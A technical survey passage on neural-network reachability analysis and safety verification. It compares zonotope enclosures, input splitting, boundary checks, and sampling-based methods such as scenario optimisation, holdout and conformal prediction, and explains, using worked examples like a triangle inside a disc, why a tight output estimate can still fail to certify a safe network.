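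On trained networks, zonotopes also lose precision with depth. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) compared the width of zonotope enclosures with the width of the outputs they found by sampling. The ratio rose from 1.08 for two layers to 1.38 for eight. In a separate test, it grew with the number of inputs, from 1.65 for two inputs to 1.77 for 20 and 360 for 100.

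Looser enclosures give weaker guarantees. On the digit classifier with 140 neurons, Tran and colleagues could prove perturbations harmless up to 0.0036 per pixel with the exact method, 0.0027 with approximate stars and 0.0025 with zonotopes. On two classifiers with a single hidden layer, approximate stars and zonotopes gave the same values.

### Splitting the input set

Dividing the input set into parts and enclosing the outputs of each part separately reduces these errors. The union of the enclosures still contains the reachable set. On a smaller part, each ReLU input has a shorter range [l, u]. If this range no longer contains both negative and positive values, the ReLU needs no approximation. If it still does, the height of the zonotope band, −ul/(u − l), halves when l and u both halve. In the two-neuron example, splitting at zero makes every enclosure in the table exact.

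The maximum-sensitivity method, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2017, relies on such splitting and works for any activation function that never decreases:

1. Divide the input set into boxes of radius δ and run the network on the centre of each.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, bound how far its output can move from its value at the centre. The weighted sum changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the largest change in the output occurs at one end of this range.
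3. Take the largest change in the layer as the radius for the next layer, and continue to the output.
4. Draw a box with the final radius around each computed output. The union of these boxes encloses the reachable set.

All neurons in a layer share one radius, so these enclosures are never tighter than the separate intervals of the 2018 method. An advantage of running the network on the centres is that an unsafe output at any of them immediately shows that the network is unsafe.

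Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm from the angles of its joints. The specification covered a wider range of angles than the training data. With a radius of 0.05, the enclosure extended beyond the safe set, but none of 5,000 random simulations produced an unsafe output, so the network was neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. Reducing the radius to 0.02 proved the network safe.

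Dividing each input range into M parts gives Mⁿ boxes for n inputs, so the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten parts per range, the robot arm needs 100 boxes and an ACAS Xu network needs 100,000. For an image of 784 pixels, halving every range would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, about 10²³⁶.

A verifier can save work by splitting only the parts of the input set whose output enclosures extend beyond the safe set, as in branch and bound. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, reduce the number of parts further. The coefficients that describe the inputs in a zonotope also appear in its output enclosure, so a constraint on the outputs becomes a constraint on the inputs. Their tool uses this link to tighten the enclosures.

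### Checking only the edge of the input set

For some networks, the outputs from the boundary of the input set are enough to prove safety. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) introduced this approach, and *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) extended it to more networks.

The basic version requires the network to be a homeomorphism on the input set, meaning that it is continuous, never gives two inputs the same output, and has a continuous inverse. Such a network maps the boundary of the input set onto the boundary of the reachable set, and the interior onto the interior.

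Suppose that the safe set is convex and that every output from the edge is safe. Because the reachable set is bounded, any line through another output leaves it in both directions, at two points on the edge. Both points are safe, so by convexity everything between them is safe, including that output. A verifier therefore only has to enclose the outputs from the edge, and it can use any of the enclosures described above.

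The two-neuron example shows why the condition matters. The difference h₁ − h₂ = x is a homeomorphism, and the inputs −1 and 1 map to the two ends of its range. The sum h₁ + h₂ = |x| is not a homeomorphism, because −1 and 1 both map to 1. Its reachable set extends down to 0, so if the specification required an output of at least 0.5, an unsafe network would pass a check of only those two inputs.

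A network can be a homeomorphism only if it has as many outputs as inputs. Some architectures are invertible by design, including neural ODEs, which compute their outputs by solving a differential equation. For other networks with smooth activation functions, Liang and colleagues use intervals to check that the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives is never zero on the input set.

This check proves only that the network is invertible near each input, so two distant inputs could still share an output. The safety argument still works because each interior input maps to an interior point of the reachable set, so the boundary of the reachable set must come from the boundary of the input set.

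Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, which means that every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This is not enough in three or more dimensions, because a thick spherical shell is simply connected but unsafe outputs could lie in the hollow inside it. Convex safe sets avoid this problem.

A classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs cannot be a homeomorphism, but it may be an open map, a function that maps open sets to open sets. The edge of the reachable set then still comes from the edge of the input set, although some edge inputs may map to the interior. Liang and colleagues prove that a network is an open map if it meets three conditions:

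- No layer is wider than the one before it.
- Every weight matrix has full rank.
- The activation functions are continuous and strictly monotonic.

ReLU fails the last condition because it is constant for negative inputs. The method therefore does not cover the ACAS Xu networks, which use ReLU and also widen from five inputs to 50 neurons.

A network may pass the determinant check on only part of the input set. Liang and colleagues then divide the input set into small boxes, discard those that pass unless they touch the edge of the input set, and enclose the outputs of the rest. The edge of the discarded region belongs to the remaining part, so if the outputs of the remaining part are safe, those of the discarded region are safe too. In one example with 40,000 boxes, 31,473 passed, and the verifier had to process only 9,071.

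**Measured savings.** In a small example with two inputs and interval enclosures, the whole input set needed 10,000 parts to prove safety, and the edge needed 400. Liang and colleagues also measured the time on larger examples:

| Network | Whole input set | Edge or remaining part | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, two inputs | 1,856 seconds | 516 seconds | 72% |
| Invertible network, two inputs | 306 seconds | 86 seconds | 72% |
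| Invertible network, three inputs | 6.4 to 6.7 seconds | 4.1 to 4.4 seconds | about 35% |
| Network that qualifies only in part, two inputs | 47 seconds | 36 seconds | 25% |

The times in the first three rows include failed attempts with coarser splits. In the last row, the determinant check takes 10 of the 36 seconds.

These networks have few inputs, and the advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If each of n input ranges is split into M parts, the whole set has Mⁿ parts and the edge has 2n·Mⁿ⁻¹. The edge has fewer parts only when M is greater than 2n, which for a 784-pixel image means more than 1,568 parts per pixel. Edge checking can still tighten an enclosure without such fine splitting. On random open-map networks with up to 80 inputs, it narrowed the zonotope output ranges by 2% to 23% on average.

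The edge of the input set is distinct from the classification boundary, which lies in output space. For a box of images, the edge consists of the images in which at least one pixel is at its lower or upper limit. The network may classify an image on the edge by a wide margin and score two classes equally for an image in the interior.

### Training a network to have tight enclosures

Fingerhut and colleagues change the network instead of the enclosure. Their architecture computes f = p − q, where p and q are networks whose outputs never decrease when an input increases. For a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, every output then lies between

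p(a) − q(b) and p(b) − q(a).

Computing both bounds takes two runs of the network. Propagating intervals through the layers gives the same bounds, but took about ten times as long in the tests. Training can also penalise the width of the enclosure directly.

Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the enclosure of an output is at least as wide as the output's total variation, the largest total of its rises and falls as the inputs increase. The total variation can exceed the width of the true range. For example, on [−1, 1], |x| falls by 1 and then rises by 1, so its total variation is 2, but its range [0, 1] has width 1. Choosing p(x) = max(0, x) and q(x) = −max(0, −x) gives [0, 2], the narrowest enclosure this architecture allows.

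In one test, a small penalty during training reduced the enclosure's width from 1.82 to 1.02 times the sampled width, with no loss of accuracy. The largest penalty removed the remaining excess but lowered the share of variance the network explained from 98% to 94%.

The benefit depends on the network's depth. With eight layers, the new enclosures were tighter than the zonotopes, averaging 1.19 times the sampled width compared with 1.38. With two layers, they were much looser, at 5.92 times the sampled width compared with 1.08 for the zonotopes. The method also requires training a new network with this architecture, so it cannot certify an ordinary network that is already in use.

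## Estimating the reachable set from sampled outputs

Exact sets and enclosures both require the network's weights, and both become slow to compute or loose as networks grow. Sampling only requires running the network. A verifier draws random inputs, runs the network on each, and fits the smallest set of a chosen shape around the outputs. This works for any architecture, but it guarantees only an ε-cover instead of an enclosure, and only with high probability, because an unlucky draw of inputs can misrepresent the outputs.

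### Fitting a set with scenario optimisation

Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, developed the method for dynamical systems, where a simulator turns a random starting state into a final state. A neural network can take the simulator's place. The ideal result would be the smallest set that contains a random output with probability at least 1 − ε, but finding it is intractable in general. Scenario optimisation instead requires the set to contain N sampled outputs:

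minimise −log det A subject to ‖Ayⱼ − b‖ ≤ 1 for j = 1, …, N.

Here yⱼ = f(xⱼ), and the inputs xⱼ are independent draws from a chosen distribution on the input set. The unknowns are a symmetric positive definite matrix A and a vector b. With the Euclidean norm, the set {y : ‖Ay − b‖ ≤ 1} is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/det A, so the program finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the samples. The problem is convex, and standard solvers can handle it. With the maximum norm and a diagonal A, the set is a box. Each side runs from the smallest to the largest sampled value of one output, so no solver is needed.

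The safe set plays no part in this program, although Anderson and Sojoudi later added it.

### How many samples are enough

A sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p).

- ε is the largest acceptable probability that a new random output falls outside the set.
- δ is the largest acceptable probability that the N samples produce a set that misses more than this. It no longer denotes the radius of an input box.
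- p is the number of parameters in the fitted shape.

Suppose a network has two outputs and the shape is a disc. The program minimises the radius r subject to ‖yⱼ − c‖ ≤ r for every sample. The disc has p = 3 parameters, two for the centre c and one for the radius. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 20 × (11.513 + 3) = 290.3, so 291 samples are enough.

This bound is not the smallest possible. Devonport and Arcak use e/(e − 1), about 1.58, in place of 2, which reduces the number to 230. Both formulas simplify a binomial condition,

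Σᵢ₌₀ᵖ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of N samples. Solving it numerically gives 159 samples for the disc.

The disc also shows why p matters. At most three points determine the smallest disc around a set of points in the plane, and removing any other point leaves the disc unchanged. An output picked at random from 292 random outputs can lie outside the smallest disc around the other 291 only if it is one of the points that determine the disc around all 292. The probability of this is at most 3/292, or about 1%, so the disc misses at most about 1% of the outputs on average. The permitted 10% is higher because an unlucky sample can produce a disc that misses more than the average.

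More flexible shapes need more samples. The table gives the sufficient number for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Shape | Parameters for m outputs | Samples for 2 outputs | Samples for 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | m + 1 | 291 | 451 |
| Box | 2m | 311 | 631 |
| Ellipsoid | m(m + 3)/2 | 331 | 1,531 |

The extra samples can allow a tighter fit. Anderson and Sojoudi give the example of outputs along a line segment, which a narrow ellipse covers much more closely than a disc. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, layers or neurons. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the number of samples needed for the disc only from 291 to 521.

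The fitted sets often cover more than the bound guarantees. Devonport and Arcak estimated the states of a powered leg brace and its user as the user stands up. With six state variables, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, they needed 1,510 samples for an ellipsoid. The ellipsoids for three moments of the movement each contained more than 99% of 46,052 new samples. Simulating the original samples took 76 minutes, and fitting the ellipsoids took 24 seconds.

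### What the guarantee means

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the fitted set contains a new random output with probability at least 1 − ε. For the disc, if we repeated the draw of 291 samples 100,000 times, we would expect at most one of the fitted discs to miss more than 10% of the outputs.

An output outside the estimated set may be rare and still be unsafe. Consider a network with one ReLU node, f(x) = max(0, 1000x − 999), whose input is uniform on [0, 1]. The output is zero for 99.9% of inputs and then rises steeply to 1. With 291 samples, there is about a 75% chance that none lands in the steep part. All sampled outputs are then zero, and the smallest interval containing them is the single point 0. This estimate satisfies the guarantee because it misses only 0.1% of the probability. However, the reachable set is [0, 1], so if outputs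 above 0.5 are unsafe, the estimate includes none of them.

Like an enclosure, the set can also be too large and extend beyond the safe set even when every output is safe.

### Testing the set on fresh samples

The sample bound above applies only to convex problems. *Nonconvex scenario optimization for data-driven reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024) extends the approach to nonconvex sets. Its "wait-and-judge" method computes ε after the fit, from the number of samples whose removal would change the fitted set. To count these samples, the method has to solve the problem again with each sample left out in turn.

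The holdout method avoids this work. It fits a set to some samples, draws M new ones, and counts how many of the new outputs fall outside. If k do, the upper bound on the probability of a miss is the largest e for which

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(M, j) eʲ(1 − e)ᴹ⁻ʲ ≥ δ.

The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer misses when the true probability of a miss is e. For larger values of e, this probability would be less than δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 110 fresh outputs are enough if all of them fall inside the set, and 136 are enough if one falls outside. The set's shape and number of parameters don't affect these numbers, because the set is already fixed when the method tests it. The method's disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance how many of the new outputs will fall outside.

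Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, compared the two methods on simulated systems, with 3,000 samples in total and δ = 10⁻⁹. For the holdout method, the table shows an even split between fitting and testing:

| System | Wait-and-judge | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator, two states | ε = 0.035 in 22 minutes | ε = 0.018 in 10 to 15 seconds |
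| Quadrotor, six states | ε = 0.051 in 5.5 hours | ε = 0.026 in 35 to 50 seconds |

Splitting the samples very unevenly between fitting and testing gave poor results. With only ten test samples, ε was 0.874 for both systems, because ten successes are weak evidence at such a high confidence level. ε was also above 0.76 when only ten samples were used for fitting, because the fitted sets were too small.

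### Resizing the set by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses fresh outputs, but it fixes ε in advance and changes the size of the set. For a disc, it proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the centre, and use the distance from it as the score of an output.
2. Compute the scores of K fresh outputs, the calibration samples, and sort them.
3. Set the radius to the ℓ-th smallest score, where ℓ is (K + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

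A new output's score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, so it is at most the ℓ-th smallest calibration score with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability averages over calibration draws. With K = 99 and ε = 0.1, the radius is the 90th smallest score, and about 46% of calibration draws give a disc that covers less than 90% of the outputs.

A higher rank gives a guarantee that holds for almost every draw. Taking the largest of 110 scores gives 90% coverage with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. The holdout method with no misses needs the same number of samples, because both calculations use the binomial distribution. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) applies this kind of calibration to dynamical systems and bases its scores on the errors of a linear model fitted to earlier data.

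In April 2026, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared conformal prediction with the holdout method and scenario optimisation. They show that conformal prediction gives a looser bound than the holdout method if it uses the number of misses in the data. Its ε has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, so the guarantee must cover all K + 1 possible counts at once, which divides δ by K + 1. In tests on the Duffing oscillator with δ = 10⁻⁹, the difference was modest:

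| Fresh samples | ε with holdout | ε with conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

Scenario optimisation can also adjust a set of fixed shape, by discarding the samples with the largest scores and shrinking the set around the rest. If it discards as many samples as conformal prediction does, both methods give the same set. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak prove a theorem equating the methods at the same ε, but their formula makes ε smaller than one over the number of samples, which is too small for practical use.

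At ordinary values, such as 1,047 samples, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, conformal prediction leaves out 51 samples and scenario optimisation leaves out 6. The conformal set in the experiment was therefore smaller. However, its 95% coverage is an average, and with confidence 1 − δ its coverage is only guaranteed to be within five percentage points of 95%. With 72,347 samples, the two sets were nearly the same.

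Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation when the same samples must determine both the set and its guarantee. They consider conformal prediction useful for correcting a poor initial set. Their experiments cover only one system with two states, but the reasons the methods differ apply to other systems too.

### Padding the convex hull

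ε-RandUP aims to contain every output, not just most of them. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, take the convex hull of the sampled outputs and extend it by a fixed distance in every direction. They call this distance ε, but here it is η, because it is a length and not a probability.

The method needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. The absolute-value network on [−1, 1] has L = 1, and its input set can be divided into 20 intervals of length 0.1. If each interval contains a sample, every input lies within 0.1 of a sampled input. Because L = 1, every output then lies within 0.1 of a sampled output, so padding of η = 0.1 covers the whole reachable set. M uniform samples miss at least one interval with probability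 at most 20 × 0.95ᴹ, which falls below 10⁻⁵ at M = 283.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Under the same conditions, with distances measured in the maximum norm, two inputs require about 7,000 samples. Five inputs, as in an ACAS Xu network, require about 85 million.

Lew and colleagues' theorem places conditions only on samples near the edge of the input set, which would greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The absolute-value network is again a counterexample, because sampling only −1 and 1 meets these conditions, but both inputs give the output 1, and a small amount of padding does not reach the output 0. The theorem is safe to use when the edge of the reachable set comes from the edge of the input set, as it does for homeomorphisms and open maps.

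One of their tests used a system with two states and a controller network with two layers of five neurons. For η = 0.02 and L = 1, they calculate that, under the same condition, 1,400 samples from the edge of the input set give a complete cover with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁴. The convex hull was more accurate than a ball around the samples and took about as long to compute.

| Method | Use of the samples | What the guarantee covers | Main requirements |
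|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario optimisation | Fit the smallest set | At least 1 − ε of the probability | Convex problem, for the sample bound above |
| Holdout | Test a fixed set | A fraction computed after the test | Fresh samples |
| Conformal prediction | Resize a set of fixed shape | At least 1 − ε, on average or with a stated confidence | Fresh samples |
| ε-RandUP | Take the convex hull and pad it | Every output, with high probability | Lipschitz constant and dense sampling |

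### Geometric accuracy needs far more samples

Missed outputs can lie far from the estimated set even when the probability of a miss is small, because in high dimensions a region with little probability can still be wide. For example, in a 100-dimensional unit ball, a smaller ball of radius 0.955 takes up only 1% of the volume. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues use this fact to show that a function with Lipschitz constant L can satisfy a requirement on all but a fraction ε of a d-dimensional ball and still violate it by Lε^(1/d) at the centre. To guarantee that the violation is at most γ everywhere, a method that relies only on samples and a Lipschitz constant needs on the order of (L/γ)ᵈ samples. They argue that removing the probabilities from the guarantee is therefore rarely worth the extra sampling.

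Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 for systems that evolve over time. They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, which is at most r only if every point of the reachable set lies within r of the estimate and every point of the estimate lies within r of the reachable set. A guarantee about probability can imply this kind of accuracy under three conditions:

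- The set of starting states has no thin spikes or cusps.
- The dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L.
- The sampling density has a positive lower bound throughout the set of starting states.

Even then, the number of samples grows roughly as (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, T is the length of time, and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. The factor e^(LT) appears because the dynamics can stretch small gaps between starting states into large gaps between final states.

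Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for independent samples. For any estimator, some system that meets the conditions requires at least

(e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

samples. With LT = 1, r = R/20 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 4,000 for two state variables and 2.2 billion for six. An ellipsoid with six variables needed only 1,510 samples in the leg-brace example, because its guarantee concerned probability alone.

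The lower bound does not apply to methods that choose new samples in response to earlier outputs. Liu and colleagues tested one such method on a simulated robot arm. It was more sample-efficient than uniform sampling, but accuracy was still harder to achieve in higher dimensions.

### When the inputs change

These probabilities refer to the distribution that produced the samples. For the network max(0, 1000x − 999), the estimate {0} misses 0.1% of outputs when x is uniform on [0, 1]. If x is instead uniform on [0.999, 1] when the network is used, the estimate misses practically all outputs.

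Suppose an output falls outside the estimated set with probability at most ε under the sampling distribution. If a new distribution makes no set of inputs more than c times as likely, that probability rises to at most cε. For ε = 0.1, this bound is useless once c reaches 10, because it is then at least 1.

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) makes the fitted set more robust by surrounding each sampled trajectory with all perturbed versions up to a distance R and fitting the set to these as well. The program may leave some of them outside the set at a penalty, which the user can adjust to balance a smaller set against better coverage. The resulting bound ε̄ limits the probability that a new trajectory, or any perturbed version of it, leaves the set.

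They measure a change of distribution by the Wasserstein distance μ, the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At most a fraction μ/R of the probability can move farther than R. The rest stays within the perturbations that the set already allows for, so the probability of a miss under the new distribution is at most

ε̄ + μ/R.

In simulations over 25 time steps, Pantazis and Chong slightly shifted the means of the starting states and disturbances and increased their spread by about 5%. The observed rate of misses stayed below the bound for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes. However, this protection can require a large R, which generally makes the set larger. For this shift they used μ = 0.0243, so keeping the additional term at or below 0.05 would require R to be at least 0.486.

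### Image-segmentation networks

Sampling can handle networks that are too large for most deterministic methods. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it outputs a score for each class at each pixel. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a conformal method for such networks. The networks had 8,294,400 outputs for the street scenes of the CamVid dataset, 262,144 for lung images, 92,416 for the eye scans of OCTA-500, and 59,136 for the digit images of M2NIST.

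Combining separate guarantees for so many outputs with the union bound would give no useful joint guarantee, even if each output left its interval with a probability of only 0.0001. The conformal method instead uses a single score for the whole output vector. It divides each output's deviation from a central value by the largest deviation in an earlier sample, and takes the largest ratio as the score. A limit on the score gives a box that contains all outputs at once.

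Hashemi and colleagues use 200,000 calibration samples and take the third-largest score as the limit. The box then contains a new output vector with probability above 0.9999, at a confidence level above 0.999999. This probability applies to random perturbations of an image, not to perturbations an attacker chooses.

A box in so many dimensions can be very loose. To tighten it, the method trains a small ReLU network or a linear model to imitate the segmentation network. It computes this simple model's reachable set with a deterministic method, then uses conformal prediction to put a box around the differences between the two models' outputs. Adding every point of the box to every point of the simple model's set gives a set with the same guarantee for the original network. If the simple model imitates the original well, the differences are small and the box enlarges the set only slightly.

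The final set gives an interval for each class score at each pixel. If one class's interval lies entirely above all the others, the pixel is robust if that class is the original prediction and non-robust otherwise. If no interval does, the pixel's status is unknown.

The simple model limits the method to perturbations of relatively few pixels. A follow-up by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, reports that the deterministic step ran out of time or memory when more pixels or the whole image were perturbed. The new version adds a clipping block to the end of the segmentation network to keep outputs within the convex hull of earlier sampled outputs. The hull contains everything the clipped network can produce, so the method no longer has to train a second network or compute its reachable set. Conformal prediction is then needed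 only to account for the difference between the clipped and original outputs.

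## Why a tight output estimate can fail to certify a safe network

Two-step verification can fail even when its localisation step works well. Anderson and Sojoudi make this point about Devonport and Arcak's sampling method in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*. The method ignores safety specifications, such as classification boundaries, so its set can locate the outputs quite accurately without establishing whether they are safe.

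### A triangle inside a disc

Anderson and Sojoudi's example is a network with two inputs and two outputs that applies a ReLU to each coordinate:

f(x) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)).

The input set contains all points with ‖x − (1, 0)‖₁ ≤ 1, or |x₁ − 1| + |x₂| ≤ 1. These points form a diamond with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). An output is safe if y₂ ≥ −0.5, so its safety level is y₂ + 0.5.

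No point in the diamond has a negative x₁, so the ReLU on x₁ changes nothing. The ReLU on x₂ leaves the upper half of the diamond unchanged and moves every point in the lower half straight up to the line y₂ = 0. The reachable set is therefore the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The lowest value of y₂ in the triangle is 0, so the worst safety level is 0.5 and the network is safe.

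Now suppose that a verifier encloses the whole output triangle in the smallest possible disc. The corners (0, 0) and (2, 0) are 2 apart, so the radius must be at least 1. The disc with centre (1, 0) and radius 1 passes through all three corners, so it is the smallest. But it reaches (1, −1), where the safety level is −0.5, so the check fails. About a fifth of the disc's area is unsafe, although the network never produces an output there.

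Anderson and Sojoudi ran this comparison with samples. They drew inputs uniformly from the diamond, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which requires 291 samples for a disc. Few samples land near the corners of the triangle, so the smallest disc around them typically has a radius of about 0.93 instead of 1. A substantial part of the smallest disc they computed still lay outside the safe set. They then used an optimisation that takes the specification into account to find a larger disc from the same samples, and this disc certified the network.

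### A larger disc that certifies

Moving the disc upwards explains how a larger disc can succeed. A disc centred at (1, c), with c ≥ 0, needs a radius of at least √(1 + c²) to reach the two bottom corners, and this radius also covers the top corner. Its lowest point then has y₂ = c − √(1 + c²), which is safe if

c + 0.5 ≥ √(1 + c²).

Squaring both sides gives c² + c + 0.25 ≥ 1 + c², so c must be at least 0.75. At c = 0.75 the radius is 1.25, and the lowest point is at 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5, exactly on the limit. This disc therefore certifies the network, although its area is 1.25² ≈ 1.56 times that of the smallest disc around the triangle. No smaller disc around the triangle certifies the network, because moving the centre sideways only increases the radius required.

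Still larger discs give better safety levels. A disc centred at (1, 2) has five times the area of the smallest one and a worst safety level of 0.26. A disc centred at (1, 10) has 101 times the area of the smallest one and a worst level of 0.45. The lower edge flattens as the disc grows, and the level approaches the true value of 0.5. The half-plane y₂ ≥ 0 gives exactly 0.5, although its area is infinite.

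A certifying disc can be smaller if it is allowed to leave out some outputs. The disc with centre (1, 0.3) and radius 0.8 reaches down to exactly −0.5 and contains about 94% of random outputs. It therefore certifies the network for ε = 0.1, and its area is less than that of the smallest disc around the triangle. Devonport and Arcak's program would be very unlikely to return this disc, because the program must include every sample and some samples almost always fall outside it.

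Using a box instead of a disc also certifies the network. The smallest box around the triangle is [0, 2] × [0, 1]. Its lower side lies on y₂ = 0, so it gives the exact safety level of 0.5. Computing this box doesn't require knowing the specification either, so the smallest disc's failure depends on the choice of shape.

### Only slack towards the unsafe side matters

These results follow a general rule. Suppose an estimate Ŷ contains the whole reachable set Y, and let r̂ be the worst safety level over Ŷ. The estimate's slack towards the unsafe side is

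r* − r̂ = min {aᵀy : y ∈ Y} − min {aᵀy : y ∈ Ŷ}.

The slack is the amount by which the estimate understates the worst safety level. The constant b cancels, so the slack depends only on how much further Ŷ extends than Y in the direction that lowers the safety level. The estimate certifies a safe network exactly when its slack is no greater than the true margin r*.

Volume, by contrast, counts slack in every direction. In the triangle example, the three estimates extend beyond the triangle by these amounts:

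| Direction | Smallest disc | Certifying disc | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Up | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Down | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The smallest disc has no slack on the triangle's left, right or top, but the specification concerns only the bottom. The certifying disc fits more tightly there, though more loosely in the other three directions. Its downward slack of 0.5 equals the network's margin, so it only just certifies the network as safe.

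A smaller estimate can therefore be less useful than a larger one. The quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, −0.6), (2, 0) and (1, 1) contains the triangle and has an area of 1.6, compared with 2 for the box. But the quadrilateral extends down to −0.6, so it fails the check that the box passes.

A different specification can reverse the ranking of the shapes. Suppose that the outputs must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5 instead. The largest value of y₁ + y₂ on the triangle is 2, so the network is again safe with a margin of 0.5. The table compares the smallest box, ellipse and disc around the triangle under each requirement:

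| Estimate | Area | Worst safety level for y₂ ≥ −0.5 | Worst safety level for y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact triangle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest box | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Smallest ellipse | 2.42 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Smallest disc | 3.14 | −0.5 | 0.09 |

Of the three approximate shapes, only the disc certifies the network for the sloped limit, although it has the largest area. The box contains the corner (2, 1), where y₁ + y₂ = 3, and the ellipse also extends too far in that direction. Which of these estimates will certify the network depends on the specification.

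A tight estimate has little excess volume, but it is informative only if it has little slack in the direction that the specification tests. A type of set chosen by volume alone may therefore be the wrong one for a given specification.

The safety check in Koller and colleagues' verifier uses only this directional information. For a zonotope with centre c and generators gⱼ, and an unsafe set {y : Ay ≤ b}, the verifier looks for a row Aᵢ with

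Aᵢc − Σⱼ |Aᵢgⱼ| > bᵢ.

The left side is the smallest value of Aᵢy on the zonotope. If it exceeds bᵢ for at least one row i, the zonotope contains no unsafe output, however far it extends in other directions. Under this test, only looseness in the directions given by the rows of A can prevent a proof.

Researchers in robust optimisation have found the same gap between estimating a quantity and making a decision that depends on it. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (2023) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed quantities. A planner sets an upper limit for each, pays per unit of each limit, and wants both to stay within their limits with a given probability. Fitting the set only to the distribution puts each limit the same number of standard deviations above its mean. This is cheapest only if one standard deviation costs the same for both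 quantities.

Suppose a margin of one standard deviation carries four times the penalty for one quantity as for the other, and the required probability is 90%. Equal margins of 1.63 standard deviations then give a total penalty about 7% higher than the best margins, which are roughly 1.4 for the quantity with the larger penalty and 2.1 for the other. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to conformal prediction by searching among sets with the required coverage for the one that leads to the best worst-case decision.

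### Overlapping scores

Classification offers a simpler example, in which separate bounds on the scores hide how the scores move together. Take a classifier with one input x in [0, 2] and the scores

y₁ = x + 1 and y₂ = x.

For every input, the class 1 score y₁ exceeds the class 2 score y₂ by exactly 1. The range of y₁ is [1, 3] and the range of y₂ is [0, 2]. From these ranges alone, a verifier can conclude only that y₁ − y₂ is at least 1 − 2 = −1, so it cannot certify that the network always chooses class 1.

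Both ranges are exact, so computing them more accurately would not help. The reachable set is a line segment from (1, 0) to (3, 2), parallel to the classification boundary y₁ = y₂. The box [1, 3] × [0, 2] is the smallest box around it, but its corner (1, 2) lies on the other side of the boundary. No input produces this corner, because the first score would require an input of 0 and the second an input of 2. The smallest disc around the segment also fails to certify the network, and its worst safety level is also −1.

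The slack grows with the size of the input set, although the margin does not change. If x ranges over [0, L], separate ranges give a lower bound of 1 − L on the score difference, which proves that class 1 always wins only when L is below 1. Splitting the input set helps, as it does for other enclosures. If [0, 2] is split into three equal parts, the ranges on each part prove a margin of at least 1/3.

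Practical verifiers use a separate range for each class's score. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for formalising neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes a certificate built from lower and upper bounds on each class score, and describes this type of condition as standard in robustness certification. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) also starts from such bounds. It constructs a worst-case output in which the correct class takes its lowest score and every other class its highest. In the example, this output is (1, 2), which no input produces. The paper then obtains a tighter bound by combining the specification with the network's last layer.

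The same problem can affect segmentation networks. If a pixel had the two scores in the example, Hashemi and colleagues' interval test would mark it as unknown, although no perturbation changes its class. The test projects the estimated output set onto a separate interval for each score, which loses the relation between the scores even if the set preserved it.

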